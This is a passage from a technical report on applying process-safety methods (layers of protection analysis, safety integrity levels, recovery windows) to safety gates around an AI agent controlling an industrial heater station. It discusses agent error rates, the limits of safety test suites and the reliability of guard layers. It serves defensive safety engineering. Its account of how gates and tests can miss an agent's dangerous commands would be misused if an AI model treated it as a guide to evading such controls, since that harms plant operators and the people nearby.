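The other columns need specific entries too. In the Merrimack Valley, Herdes and Campbell note, Columbia Gas had to get the state's permission to use technicians qualified elsewhere, and installing gas pipe indoors was a job for licensed plumbers, so an entry of "a technician" would have been too vague. Access took more than travel, since the company had to call locksmiths to get into some properties, according to the NTSB. The recovery also needed people who were not repairing anything. The electricity company cut the power to remove sources of ignition, and fire crews were on hand when it came back on.

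For the heater station, the record might list a technician qualified on that burner, a key from the depot for the site gate, and a company rule against working alone after dark. Under that rule, a trip at night needs two people. An engineer who knows the site could write this down in an afternoon. It is harder to keep the record correct when staff leave or someone moves the key.

### The recovery window

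After the heater station's 12-hour window, a tripped burner moves from the first row of the table to the third. A late reset may even be dangerous. If someone relights the burner under a tank of solidified product, the product near the heat melts first and expands under a solid crust, and the relief vent may also be blocked.

Everything the recovery requires has to fit inside the window:

*d + w + v + r < W*

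Here *d* is the time until someone notices the trip, *w* is the wait for a free technician, *v* is the time for travel and access, *r* is the time for the work at the burner, and *W* is the recovery window. The company can shorten *d* with an alarm and *w* with an on-call rota, but it can do little about *v* once the station is built.

If the burner trips at 10 p.m., the product will solidify at 10 a.m. Nobody is on call, and the first technician sets off at 7 a.m. If everything goes well, the burner is lit again by 8:40, with 80 minutes to spare. But if the technician finds at 8:40 that the igniter is broken and the spare is at the depot, the round trip takes three hours and the burner can't be running before 11:50, after the product has solidified. The record should allow for a failed first attempt, or the technician should carry an igniter in the van.

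The window itself also changes. A rough model assumes that the tank loses heat in proportion to the difference between its temperature and that of the air outside, which gives

*W = τ* ln[(*T₀ − Tₐ*) / (*Tₛ − Tₐ*)]

where *T₀* is the product's temperature at the trip, *Tₛ* is the temperature at which it solidifies, and *Tₐ* is the air temperature. The time constant *τ* measures how slowly the tank cools, and it depends mainly on the insulation and the amount of product. If the product starts at 80 °C, solidifies at 50 °C and stands in 10 °C air, a *τ* of 21.4 hours gives the usual window of 12 hours.

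On a −10 °C night, the window shrinks to about 8 hours and 40 minutes. If the agent had also lowered the setpoint to 70 °C to save gas, and the tank had settled at that temperature, the window would be about 6 hours and 10 minutes. After a trip at 10 p.m., the product in the tank would then be solid soon after 4 a.m., almost three hours before the morning technician sets off. Lowering the setpoint would do no harm at the time, but it would make a later trip much harder to undo. Moving half the product to the second tank would also shorten the window, because a smaller amount cools faster. The actual windows are probably shorter than these figures, because thin pipes lose heat faster than a full tank and would block first.

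A problem that can be fixed remotely at first may later require someone on site. On July 4, 2026, traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco trapped dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis. A stuck car with charge in its battery can drive away once the road clears, with remote help if necessary, but some of these cars idled for so long that they had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) also describes idling cars running out of power and blocking traffic for hours.

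Many people nearby reported losing phone service that night. Phil Koopman, a researcher on autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Delays like these drain the battery, so a shortage of remote assistants can leave cars needing a tow.

The state of the equipment can also determine whether there is anything to undo. According to CrowdStrike, Windows computers that came online after 05:27 UTC on the day of its outage were unaffected, because the company had withdrawn the faulty file by then. Many computers that were already running needed repairs.

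An action's class therefore has to depend on the time and the state of the plant as well as the command's name. At the heater station, this means classifying a trip when the agent requests it, using the tank's temperature and level, the weather, the road and the on-call list. If the trip would be hard to undo, that would be a good reason to wake a technician at once, but it would not by itself justify refusing the trip, since the tank may be overheating. Shutdown commands need different gating for that reason. Waghmare and Sufi let a tool's class vary with the arguments in the call, which works for a setpoint because the agent must send a number. "Trip the burner" has no arguments, so the gate would have to get this information elsewhere.

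## Layers of protection analysis applied to an agent's command

An engineer who knows how hard a trip would be to undo still needs to know how often the agent will send a bad command and whether the heater station's existing safeguards could handle one. For ordinary equipment, plants usually answer both questions with layers of protection analysis (LOPA).

Several chemical companies developed versions of LOPA internally in the 1990s, partly because early standards for safety instrumented systems would have required a minimum reliability based on how bad an accident could be, with little regard for the plant's other safeguards. Engineers wanted a way to show that a system was already protected well enough. Companies published their methods in 1997, and a textbook followed in 2001. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), which the textbook's principal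 authors wrote with a colleague, recounts this history and estimates that engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses. IEC 61511 describes the method in an informative annex, so companies can use it but don't have to.

### How the calculation works

Each analysis covers a scenario, which is one cause paired with one consequence. The steps below are established plant practice.

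1. Describe the consequence and decide how severe it is.
2. Name the cause and estimate how many times a year it happens.
3. List the protection layers that could stop this sequence, and give each a probability of failure on demand (PFD).
4. Add any conditional modifiers. These are the probabilities of circumstances that the harm also needs, such as someone being nearby or a gas cloud finding a spark.
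5. Multiply everything together and compare the result with the tolerable frequency, which is how often the company is prepared to let this outcome happen.

As a formula:

*f = c × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × m*

Here *f* is the frequency of the outcome, *c* is the frequency of the cause, and *m* is the product of the modifiers. Every factor other than *c* is a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a fuel valve sticks open once in ten years (0.1 a year). An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten (0.1), and the high-temperature trip fails one time in a hundred (0.01). The vessel then overheats 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company can tolerate at most 0.00001 a year, it needs another layer with a PFD of 0.1, or a more reliable trip. The numbers are usually powers of ten, so an analyst can multiply them by adding exponents. Bridges and colleagues criticize companies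 that buy software for this.

### What counts as a layer

Most of the skill in LOPA is in deciding which safeguards not to count. In process plants, a safeguard has to pass four tests before it counts.

A protection layer must be **independent** of the cause and of the other layers. If a bad configuration stops the remote controller, an alarm that relies on the controller's readings can't count as protection against that failure. The layer must also be **specific** to the consequence. The relief vent may keep the tank from bursting, but it doesn't protect a person standing where the hot product comes out. The layer must be **dependable**, which usually means it cuts the frequency of the consequence at least tenfold. It must also be **auditable**, so that someone can test it and check the records.

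The independence test also applies to people. Bridges and colleagues count a work group, such as an operations shift, only once per scenario. If the same shift approves the agent's commands and answers the alarms, it gets one credit.

### The agent as a cause

A tank heats up in the same way whether a person, a broken controller or an agent raised the setpoint. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, makes this point from 45 years in process automation. Most AI safety work, he argues, tries to make the system trustworthy, while process safety assumes that anyone or anything in control will eventually be wrong. LOPA therefore doesn't need a theory of why an agent makes mistakes. It needs a frequency:

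*c = n × q*

where *n* is the number of commands of one type per year and *q* is the share that are wrong in a way that could cause this consequence. A setpoint that is far too low counts towards solidified product but not towards overheating, so *q* differs between scenarios. This formula is an illustrative extension of LOPA, not established practice.

IEC 61511 limits how reliable engineers may assume an ordinary control system to be. Under clause 8.2.2, they must assume that its dangerous failures start an accident sequence at least 10⁻⁵ times per hour. That is about once in 11 years, or 0.088 times a year, which most companies round to 0.1. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, uses the same limit for control systems that are not safety-related.

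Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis and has long served on the US committee for these standards, thinks the limit is pessimistic. It implies that a very small plant with 100 control loops would have ten such failures a year, which is more than most people experience. He still defends the limit because people change settings or leave loops in manual. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate is also claiming the loop is a safety-critical controller of at least SIL 1, and then has to design and test it as one.

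A language-model agent would have trouble meeting even this limit. If it changed the setpoint 1,000 times a year, it could make only one dangerous error in about 11,400 changes. If it loaded 50 configurations a year, it could make only one in about 570 loads. It would be strange to assume that a new agent is more reliable than a control loop, even though a company could dispute whether the clause covers agents.

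If an agent makes no errors in *N* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below one in 11,400 therefore takes about 34,000 trials without an error. Published tests are much smaller. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent that can command motors at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in the US, and its safety suite has 50 scenarios. A perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 6%. The correct response in all 50 scenarios is to refuse, so a system that refused every command with a sensible error message would also pass.

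More trials would help less than this arithmetic suggests, because a measured error rate depends on which plant states the testers include. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four small language models on the same command in two machine states, one safe and one unsafe. For example, setting a machine to 100 rpm is safe if the light beam guarding it is clear but unsafe if something is blocking the beam. When the models saw only the command, one allowed everything and scored 34%, while another denied everything and scored 66%. The scores differed because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe. With more safe cases than unsafe, the ranking would have reversed.

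Neither of those two models got both answers right for any of the 15 pairs. When also given the rules and the state of the machine, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst still got none. Current frontier models would probably do much better with that information, but no model can reliably distinguish two situations if its input is the same for both.

Suppose that raising the setpoint at the heater station to 90 °C is safe with a full tank but dangerous with a nearly empty one, and that the tank is nearly empty 1% of the time. An agent that never checks the level would score 99% on a test drawn from the whole year but would be wrong every time the tank was nearly empty. The real share of bad commands could be well above 1%, because an agent may send more commands when something unusual is happening.

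Multiplying *n* by *q* also assumes that errors are accidental. Someone who manipulates the agent can wait until the tank is nearly empty before causing an error. The heater station calculations leave out such deliberate attacks. IEC 61511 has required a separate security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system since its 2016 edition.

### A configuration load that ends in a solid tank

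The first case is about recovery burden, meaning the work, time and loss involved in putting things right. All its numbers are illustrative. The agent loads 50 configurations a year, and one in 50 cuts the link to the remote controller. When that happens, the controller stops, the burner goes out and the product starts to cool. The probability that no technician arrives within 12 hours is 0.1.

*50 × 1/50 × 0.1 = 0.1 solidified tanks a year*

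The company has decided to tolerate one solidified tank in a hundred years, or 0.01 a year, so it needs one more layer with a PFD of 0.1.

A trial load like the one some routers use could count as a protection layer, but only if the timer that restores the old configuration keeps running when the new one fails. A second technician on call probably wouldn't count, because both technicians would leave from the same depot and take the same road.

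The same bad load also has a smaller consequence, which LOPA treats as a separate scenario. About once a year, someone has to drive out and replace the controller. If the company can accept two of these visits a year, it doesn't need to reduce them. Trial loading would reduce both the visits and the solidified tanks. A backup electric heater would reduce only the solidified tanks, since someone would still have to replace the controller.

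Bridges and colleagues give a very similar example. A water pipe's electric heating loses power once a year, and the pipe freezes only if this happens in freezing weather, which Houston has for about one week in 52. Multiplying one failure a year by 1/52 gives 0.02 frozen pipes a year. But freezing weather can cause power failures, and if the yearly failure happens in freezing weather, the correct figure is one a year.

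The 0.1 chance of a late technician has the same weakness. It's an average over the year, but a bad load in January is much more likely to end in a solid tank than one in July, because the recovery window is shorter and the road may be closed. The gate could hold configuration loads on cold nights, which would do almost no harm if the new settings aren't urgent.

The frequency should not also be multiplied by the fraction of the year that is cold. Bridges and colleagues call this kind of adjustment very dangerous. In their example, a batch reaction takes eight hours, and losing the cooling causes a runaway only during two of them. An analyst who counts only those two hours overlooks that the cooling may have failed earlier without anyone noticing. A configuration fault can go unnoticed in the same way. If the agent loads a wrong low-temperature alarm limit in July, the error has no effect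 until January, when the alarm fails to sound. The calculation has to include every load since someone last checked the alarm.

### Recovery burden as a consequence

Giving a solidified tank its own tolerable frequency is close to what plants already do. Companies often rank risks on a matrix of severity against frequency, with separate scales for injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, which usually includes downtime and damaged equipment. Bridges and colleagues describe severity categories based on property damage as well as deaths, the highest of which starts at $100 million or the potential for several deaths. IEC's *EN 61511-3:2017* (2017) also allows companies to apply its guidance to asset protection.

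For one station, then, recovery burden may be little different from asset loss. There is also a good economic objection to giving it a fixed target. Suppose clearing a solidified tank costs $500,000. If 0.1 tanks solidify a year, the average loss is $50,000 a year, and a layer with a PFD of 0.1 would save $45,000 of that. The company should buy the layer if it costs less than $45,000 a year and probably not if it costs more. A fixed target of 0.01 tanks a year would require the company to buy the layer at any price.

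The new category is more useful when many sites share the same technicians. One burner reset costs too little to register on most financial scales. But a dip in gas pressure, or a faulty configuration sent to 20 stations at once, could overwhelm two technicians. Twenty separate analyses, each assuming that a technician will arrive in time nine times out of ten, would not account for this. The company needs to limit how many stations can require a visit on the same day, and a cost per visit doesn't do that. A fixed target also makes sense when the burden falls on other people, as it did on the Merrimack Valley households that waited months for gas.

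Another difference is that the method now counts a safe shutdown as a bad outcome. A gate that added recovery burden and injury risk into one score might therefore block a trip in an emergency. Keeping each consequence in its own scenario, as LOPA does, avoids this. The cause frequency for recovery burden should include only trips that the agent should not have sent, since a trip that prevents a fire is a working protection layer.

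### A setpoint that injures someone

In the second case, the agent sets the temperature dangerously high, and hot product comes out of the vent onto someone nearby. The values are again illustrative.

| Term | Value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous setpoint commands | 2 a year | 1,000 changes, one in 500 dangerously high |
| Limit check lets the command through | 0.1 | The gate compares each setpoint with a permitted range |
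| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 | The operator can lower the setpoint from the control room |
| Person present | 0.1 | The station is unstaffed |
| Injuries without the high-temperature trip | 0.002 a year | The four values multiplied |
| Tolerable frequency | 0.00001 a year | Set by the company |
| PFD needed from the trip | 0.005 | 0.00001 divided by 0.002 |

The trip must therefore fail no more than once in 200 demands, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. The calculation is quick, but each 0.1 in it needs to be justified.

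The operator's figure is conventional. HSE gives 0.1 as typical for a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve.

The credit for the limit check is harder to justify. Clause 9.3 of IEC 61511 caps the credit for an ordinary control system as a protection layer at a factor of 10, and a gate built as ordinary software presumably deserves no more. Kenexis also points to a limit of two items per scenario in clause 9.3.4. If the agent acts through the control system, and the limit check and the alarm also run there, the scenario has three items and exceeds that limit. The engineer then has to remove one of the 0.1 factors, which raises the injury frequency to 0.02 a year and means the trip needs a PFD of 0.0005. This is a good reason to run the limit check on separate hardware.

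The usual calculation can also be misleading when an agent makes many mistakes. If demands on the first layer come more than twice as often as its tests, Bridges and colleagues replace the cause frequency with the layer's failure rate, which is 2 × PFD / *T*, where *T* is the number of years between tests. With a PFD of 0.1 and a yearly test, the layer fails 0.2 times a year. For two wrong commands a year, the usual calculation also gives 0.2. For 20 wrong commands, it gives 2 a year, while the corrected figure is still 0.2.

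This correction is reasonable for a valve, which breaks at roughly the same rate however many demands it gets. But if a limit check permits 90 °C because nobody considered a nearly empty tank, it will let through every such command, and the harm grows with the number of commands. Applying the correction to this check would make an error-prone agent look about as safe as a careful one.

The chance of someone being present depends on what people do after the alarm. Bridges and colleagues' guidance gives 0.1 for remote sites where workers spend less than an hour a day, and 1 if human error caused the event, presumably because the person who made the mistake is often nearby. An agent's error doesn't place anyone nearby, so 0.1 seems fair unless people respond to the alarm by going to look, for which the guidance also gives 1. If the operator sends a technician to an overheating tank, the required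 PFD again falls to 0.0005. The alarm procedure should therefore tell people to stay away until the temperature has dropped. Bridges and colleagues would rather leave out modifiers like this one, because estimates below 1 have normally proved wrong in catastrophes.

If both of these factors of 0.1 are removed, the trip needs a PFD of 0.00005. It would then be much easier to address the cause. The company could limit the agent to 100 setpoint changes a year, which would cut the frequency tenfold if the error rate per change stays the same. It could also fit a burner too small to overheat the tank at any setpoint.

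### Values that nobody has checked

Calculations like these are easy to do badly. Bridges and colleagues say a major problem is that people pick values from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves them, or without maintaining it so that it keeps achieving them. Both principal authors work for a consultancy that teaches LOPA, so they stand to gain when companies need help with it, but much of their advice is to use it less. Some of the method's originators expected companies to apply it to 1–5% of the scenarios they identified, but some companies now apply it to all of them.

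Their best example is the relief valve, which most people would trust. Several companies found that the valves themselves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. The same pipe often has a second valve that maintenance crews close while they work, and it had been left closed 1% to 4% of the time, even when tagged as sealed open. A later guidebook assigns a relief valve with such a shut-off valve a PFD no better than 0.1 until the site proves that it does better.

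A gate could easily have the same problem. Its code might catch 999 dangerous commands in 1,000, but if the gate is in bypass mode 2% of the time because engineers forget to switch it back after maintenance, its PFD is at least 0.02. Bridges and colleagues insist that a layer's PFD must cover everything that could disable it, including software bypasses, which a test of the gate's code alone would miss.

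One advantage of a gate over a relief valve is that it can log everything it stops. Bridges and colleagues think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for each accident, but estimate that they actually report about two. Each dangerous command a gate refuses is a near miss, and the log can record it with the time it happened. Someone still has to read the log and decide which refusals mattered, since many may only involve a setpoint the agent wasn't allowed to change, as most did in Joo and Kim's South Korean trial.

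Even carefully chosen values are rough. Bridges and colleagues put the uncertainty in a typical value at a factor of ten either way. They don't expect the errors to cancel out, because the same managers and maintenance crews look after all the layers. They compare this with nuclear power, where analysts predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns and three unpublished ones in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per thousand. The unpublished ones can't be checked, and the number of reactor-years looks out of date, but doubling that number would only halve the rate.

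They conclude that a calculated risk below 10⁻⁴ a year is meaningless. In another document, their firm, Process Improvement Institute, doubts that industry can reliably achieve targets below 10⁻³. The injury target of 10⁻⁵ a year is lower than both figures, so the heater station's engineers shouldn't believe that a trip with a PFD of 0.005 will hold injuries to one in 100,000 years. They can still use the calculation to compare options, such as a better trip and fewer setpoint changes. The same document reports that its writers have never seen an accident involving two properly designed and maintained layers, which suggests that testing the trip matters more than refining the calculation.

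### Two attempts to quantify safeguards for agents

Two groups have proposed methods this year for assigning numbers to AI agent safeguards. Neither is established practice, and the two methods combine their numbers very differently.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a score for each path by which a failure could spread through a system, for example from a corrupted sensor reading to a robot's motors. The score is the product of five factors (how often the threat arises, how reachable the system is, how easily the threat could exploit it, how severe the result is, and how far the damage spreads) divided by *K*, the effectiveness of the controls. *K* is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them, so it plays the same role as 1/PFD in LOPA.

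*K* comes from a model in which the system moves at random between states such as compromised, detected, contained and recovered. For a warehouse robot over a window of 0.75 seconds, *K* is 1.527. The controls cut the chance of catastrophe from about 0.77 to 0.51, whereas a single ordinary LOPA layer would cut it to a tenth of its original value. The robot's final score, 2,563,283, is less precise than it looks, because it has no units and is the product of default values that the researchers chose. They also simulated 5,000 runs, which show how the score changes with those values but not how often real robots crash.

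Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are only for comparison and say future work should replace expert-assigned values with measurements. The comparisons could help an engineer choose what to improve first. In the robot example, that might be detection or response, since weakening either one raised the score most. But the score already includes severity, so a plant can't compare the score with a tolerable frequency of injury. For the heater station, a technician's visit would also make no difference unless the model's window were at least 12 hours.

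The other proposal, from May, is closer to a gate. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that an agent's plan needs three separate checks. The first asks whether the plan follows the user's intentions and the rules, the second whether current conditions are ones in which the agent may act, and the third whether each movement stays safe as it happens. The probability that the whole system is safe is

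*P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃*

where *p₁* is the chance that the first guarantee holds, *p₂* is the chance that the second holds given the first, and *p₃* is the chance that the third holds given the other two. This requires no assumption of independence. For a robot in a care home, they use 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which gives 0.857.

The word "layer" is misleading here. In LOPA, each extra layer helps because harm happens only if every layer fails. In this architecture, each layer checks something different, so the system is safe only if all of them hold. Bensalem and colleagues give stand-alone failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Multiplying these, as the LOPA formula does, would give a 0.0004 chance of harm. Their own calculation gives a 0.143 chance that at least one guarantee fails, more than 300 times as high.

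The specificity test determines which formula to use. At the heater station, the limit check and the high-temperature trip can each prevent the same tank from overheating, so their PFDs multiply. A check that the agent is authorised to use the drain does not affect temperature, so it cannot make up for a broken trip.

The researchers' probabilities are illustrative and only loosely connected to published results. They base the 0.95 on one tool that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in a benchmark and another that stopped every hazardous action in one set of tests. Neither result is the probability that a care robot's plan is acceptable. They base the second layer's stand-alone value of 0.90 on a finding that language models failed to detect about 12% of out-of-domain queries, and on the assumption that a purpose-built checker would do better. They raise this value to 0.94 because they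 assume the first check removes some difficult cases. Without that benefit in the second and third checks, the overall figure falls from 0.857 to 0.787.

These are also probabilities per plan, while plants measure risk in events per year. If each plan has a 0.857 probability of keeping every guarantee, an agent that carried out 50 plans a year would break at least one guarantee in about seven of them. Bensalem and colleagues note that replacing the underlying model requires estimating all the probabilities again from new runs. A company that updates its agent every few months would have to repeat its 34,000 trials after each update.

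## Safety integrity levels and what they would require of a gate

In the layers of protection analysis, the heater station needed a high-temperature trip with a PFD of 0.005. A safety integrity level (SIL) adds design requirements to a target like this. These levels were written for equipment like the trip rather than for gates, and only some parts of a gate could meet them.

### The four levels

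The bands below are established practice. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Level | Low demand: PFD | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when it is needed. If the trip cuts the gas for no reason, engineers call that a safe failure, although at the heater station it would still take up more than three hours of a technician's time.

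IEC 61511 classifies a safety function as low demand if it has to act no more than once a year, and as high demand if it has to act more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. Ed Marszal of Kenexis calls the split between high demand and continuous mode "a distinction without a difference".

The two columns exist because a broken safeguard can be discovered by a test or by an accident. Suppose a company tests a trip once a year. If the trip is needed once in 50 years, a test will almost certainly find a fault first, so the relevant measure is the probability that the trip is broken when it is needed. If the trip is needed every week, the next demand comes within days of a fault and leads to an accident, so accidents occur about as often as the trip breaks. The chipmaker Analog Devices points out that they can't occur more often than that,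 and that the two measures agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, a little over a year.

### How a busy agent changes the column

A demand on the gate is a dangerous command that it ought to refuse. The heater station's agent sends two of these among its 1,000 setpoint changes a year, so the gate belongs in the second column. If the agent made only 400 changes a year, the same gate would face 0.8 demands a year and belong in the first. The trip behind the gate stays in low demand either way, because the limit check and the operator should let only about 0.02 of these commands a year reach it.

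At SIL 2, the hardware requirement depends on the demand mode. A low-demand function can run on a single set of equipment, but a high-demand one must keep working after any one hardware fault. SIL 3 requires this in every mode, and SIL 4 requires the function to survive two faults.

The choice of measure can also change the level. For high-demand functions, IEC 61511 allows either PFD or failures per hour and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, give the example of a valve that must open when pressure builds up in a flare system, with a mechanical device behind it. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the valve function's required PFD falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, which takes it from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The same figures imply a limit of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per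 hour at any demand rate, which is only SIL 1. Two competent engineers could therefore give the same gate different levels, so readers of a SIL claim for a high-demand gate need to know which measure was used.

Sources also disagree somewhat about where low demand ends. The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, also requires that demands come no more than twice as often as tests. Lundteigen and colleagues call this criterion outdated. Marszal thinks the one-year line is technically wrong and that test frequency should decide. Frequent testing is a problem for valves because they wear out. In the flare example, 20 demands a year would mean about 36 tests a year. Rather than run that many, Lundteigen and colleagues would count successful responses to demands as tests too.

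Marszal's rule makes more sense for a gate than a calendar-based rule. Testing a software check every morning with a dangerous setpoint wears nothing out, and with 20 real demands a year, the daily test would nearly always reveal a broken gate before a dangerous command reached it.

### Failure rates and test intervals

The usual formula for a single-channel function in low demand takes only a few steps to derive. Assume the function works right after a test, and that dangerous faults nobody can see arise at a constant rate *λ*. After a time *t*, the chance that one has arisen is about *λt*, as long as that is small. With a test every *T* years, the chance climbs steadily from zero to *λT* and then drops back to zero. Its average is

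*PFD = λT / 2*

If a trip has 0.01 of these faults a year and the company tests it yearly, its PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. That is SIL 2 and exactly what the heater station needs. If the company tests it only every two years, the PFD doubles to 0.01 and the trip drops to SIL 1. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that every test finds every fault and that someone repairs each one promptly.

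The rate *λ* has to cover the whole chain from sensor to valve. Lundteigen and colleagues use made-up but realistic rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for a pressure sensor, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the logic and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve. The valve contributes 73% of the total and the logic about 2%. The chain's PFD is 0.018 (SIL 1) with a yearly test and 0.0045 (SIL 2) with a test every three months. For a gate, this suggests worrying less about the computer that makes the decision than about the level sensor it relies on and the switch that blocks the command.

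The formula can also make a gate look safer than it is. Suppose a gate runs on an ordinary server that fails dangerously once in ten years, and the company tests it every day. Its PFD is about 0.00014, which is in the SIL 3 band. A safety engineer would not accept that rating, because the formula covers only random hardware failures.

### Faults that no failure rate describes

A limit check may permit 90 °C because nobody considered a nearly empty tank. It will still pass its test every morning because it meets its specification, and new hardware built to the same specification would behave the same way.

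This is a systematic failure. It has a definite cause in the design, specification or procedures, and it recurs under the same conditions until that cause is changed. The IEC standards address systematic faults mainly by setting requirements for how engineers work. Engineers must write down what the function has to do, review that specification, trace each test to a requirement and have someone independent check the result, using more demanding methods at higher levels. A SIL claim therefore needs evidence of this work as well as the required PFD and hardware fault tolerance, so a gate with a PFD of 0.005 but no written specification has no SIL.

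Learned models are a poor fit for safety integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, gives the fullest account of why. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Training data takes the place of a written specification, so a tester has no individual requirement to check a behaviour against. Engineers usually give each hazard its own safeguard and test it separately, but extra training examples that fix one behaviour can disturb another. Conventional test methods rely on a program's structure roughly matching that of the problem, which isn't true of a neural network. Operating conditions also drift away from those in the training data.

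Khlaaf (2023) goes further in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that measuring the safety of software as if its failures were random is technically infeasible and hides the design errors that cause them. Such measurement does hide design errors, since an engineer cannot tell from an error rate what to fix, but calling it infeasible is too strong. If the conditions that trigger a systematic fault occur at random times, so do the failures, and their frequency can still be meaningful for a given mix of conditions. TR 5469 accepts statistical evaluation on that basis, as long as the test data resemble what the system will encounter in use.

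Existing measurements of agents aren't reassuring. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks, and found that accuracy rose but reliability barely improved. It defines reliability as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with faults and rewording, and can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Models newer than those tested may do better. A SIL is a claim about rare, dangerous failures. The paper leaves safety violations out of its overall score because an average can hide such failures, as when an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

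### Ways to let AI in

TR 5469 offers a classification, as an example rather than a rule, based on two questions. One is how well existing safety standards cover the technology. Class I technology fits them, Class II needs extra methods as well, and for Class III nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The other is how close the technology sits to the safety function:

- at level A, it is part of the safety system;
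- at level B, engineers use it only while developing the system;
- at level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly;
- at level D, separation and control of its behaviour keep it from affecting the function at all.

The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. The heater station's agent does this, because each dangerous setpoint that gets past the gate may lead to a demand on the trip. A large language model looks like Class III, or Class II at best. Class III technology has no accepted route at levels A to C, but at level D the existing standards are enough for any class. Levels A to C also rule out learning during operation, which might exclude an agent that keeps notes on its past refusals.

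On this reading, TR 5469 gives a company a strong reason to move its agent towards level D. A gate helps, but an ordinary one probably isn't enough to reach level D, because if a gate misses some dangerous setpoints, the agent can still affect how often the trip has to work.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can't set requirements. Its three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a listing from the German standards body, describes Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. A gate is closest to the third case. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when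 its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. That is the latest stage on record, so a company designing a gate in late 2026 should plan around the existing standards and TR 5469.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, share Koelemij's preference for guarding against an AI's mistakes over relying on the AI to be trustworthy. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that engineers fully understand, but admit that the main weakness of this approach is that the guard may need AI too. For example, a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other cars are, and usually needs AI to see them.

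Gating is easier in plants. The heater station's gate can read temperature and level from ordinary instruments, so a simple program can decide whether 90 °C is safe by comparing it with a limit. Configuration loads are harder to gate because the gate must predict what a page of new control logic will do to a burner.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss resilience, which means accepting some failures, recovering from them and learning from them. They consider it suitable for new technology, but not directly applicable where failures are irreversible or otherwise too serious. This matches the recoverability classes fairly well, since a company can let an agent learn from small setpoint changes but not from opening the drain.

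Even a simple guard needs careful design. TR 5469 warns that limits can be so tight that the AI merely copies them, which defeats the purpose of using AI. It also warns against checking only the command when the plant responds slowly. Hot metal in a heater keeps warming the tank after the gas is off, so the guard has to act early enough to keep the temperature within its limit.

### How many trials a claim needs

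For parts that engineers cannot fully analyse, trials are the main alternative. If a gate's true PFD were 0.1, it would get through 29 independent trials without a failure only 4.7% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. A clean run of 29 therefore supports a PFD below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The 3/*N* rule used for the agent's error rate approximates the exact condition for a claimed PFD *p*:

*N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*

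| PFD to demonstrate | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | What the number would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | Entry to SIL 1 |
| 0.01 | 299 | Entry to SIL 2 |
| 0.005 | 598 | The heater station's trip |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | Entry to SIL 3 |

A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials instead of 299 for a PFD of 0.01.

These numbers are small, and a company could run 3,000 simulated commands overnight. The targets in the second column of the SIL table are much harder to demonstrate by testing. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years at one station or nearly two years across 20. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁶ would take 342 years at one station. Engineers use failure data for the individual components instead.

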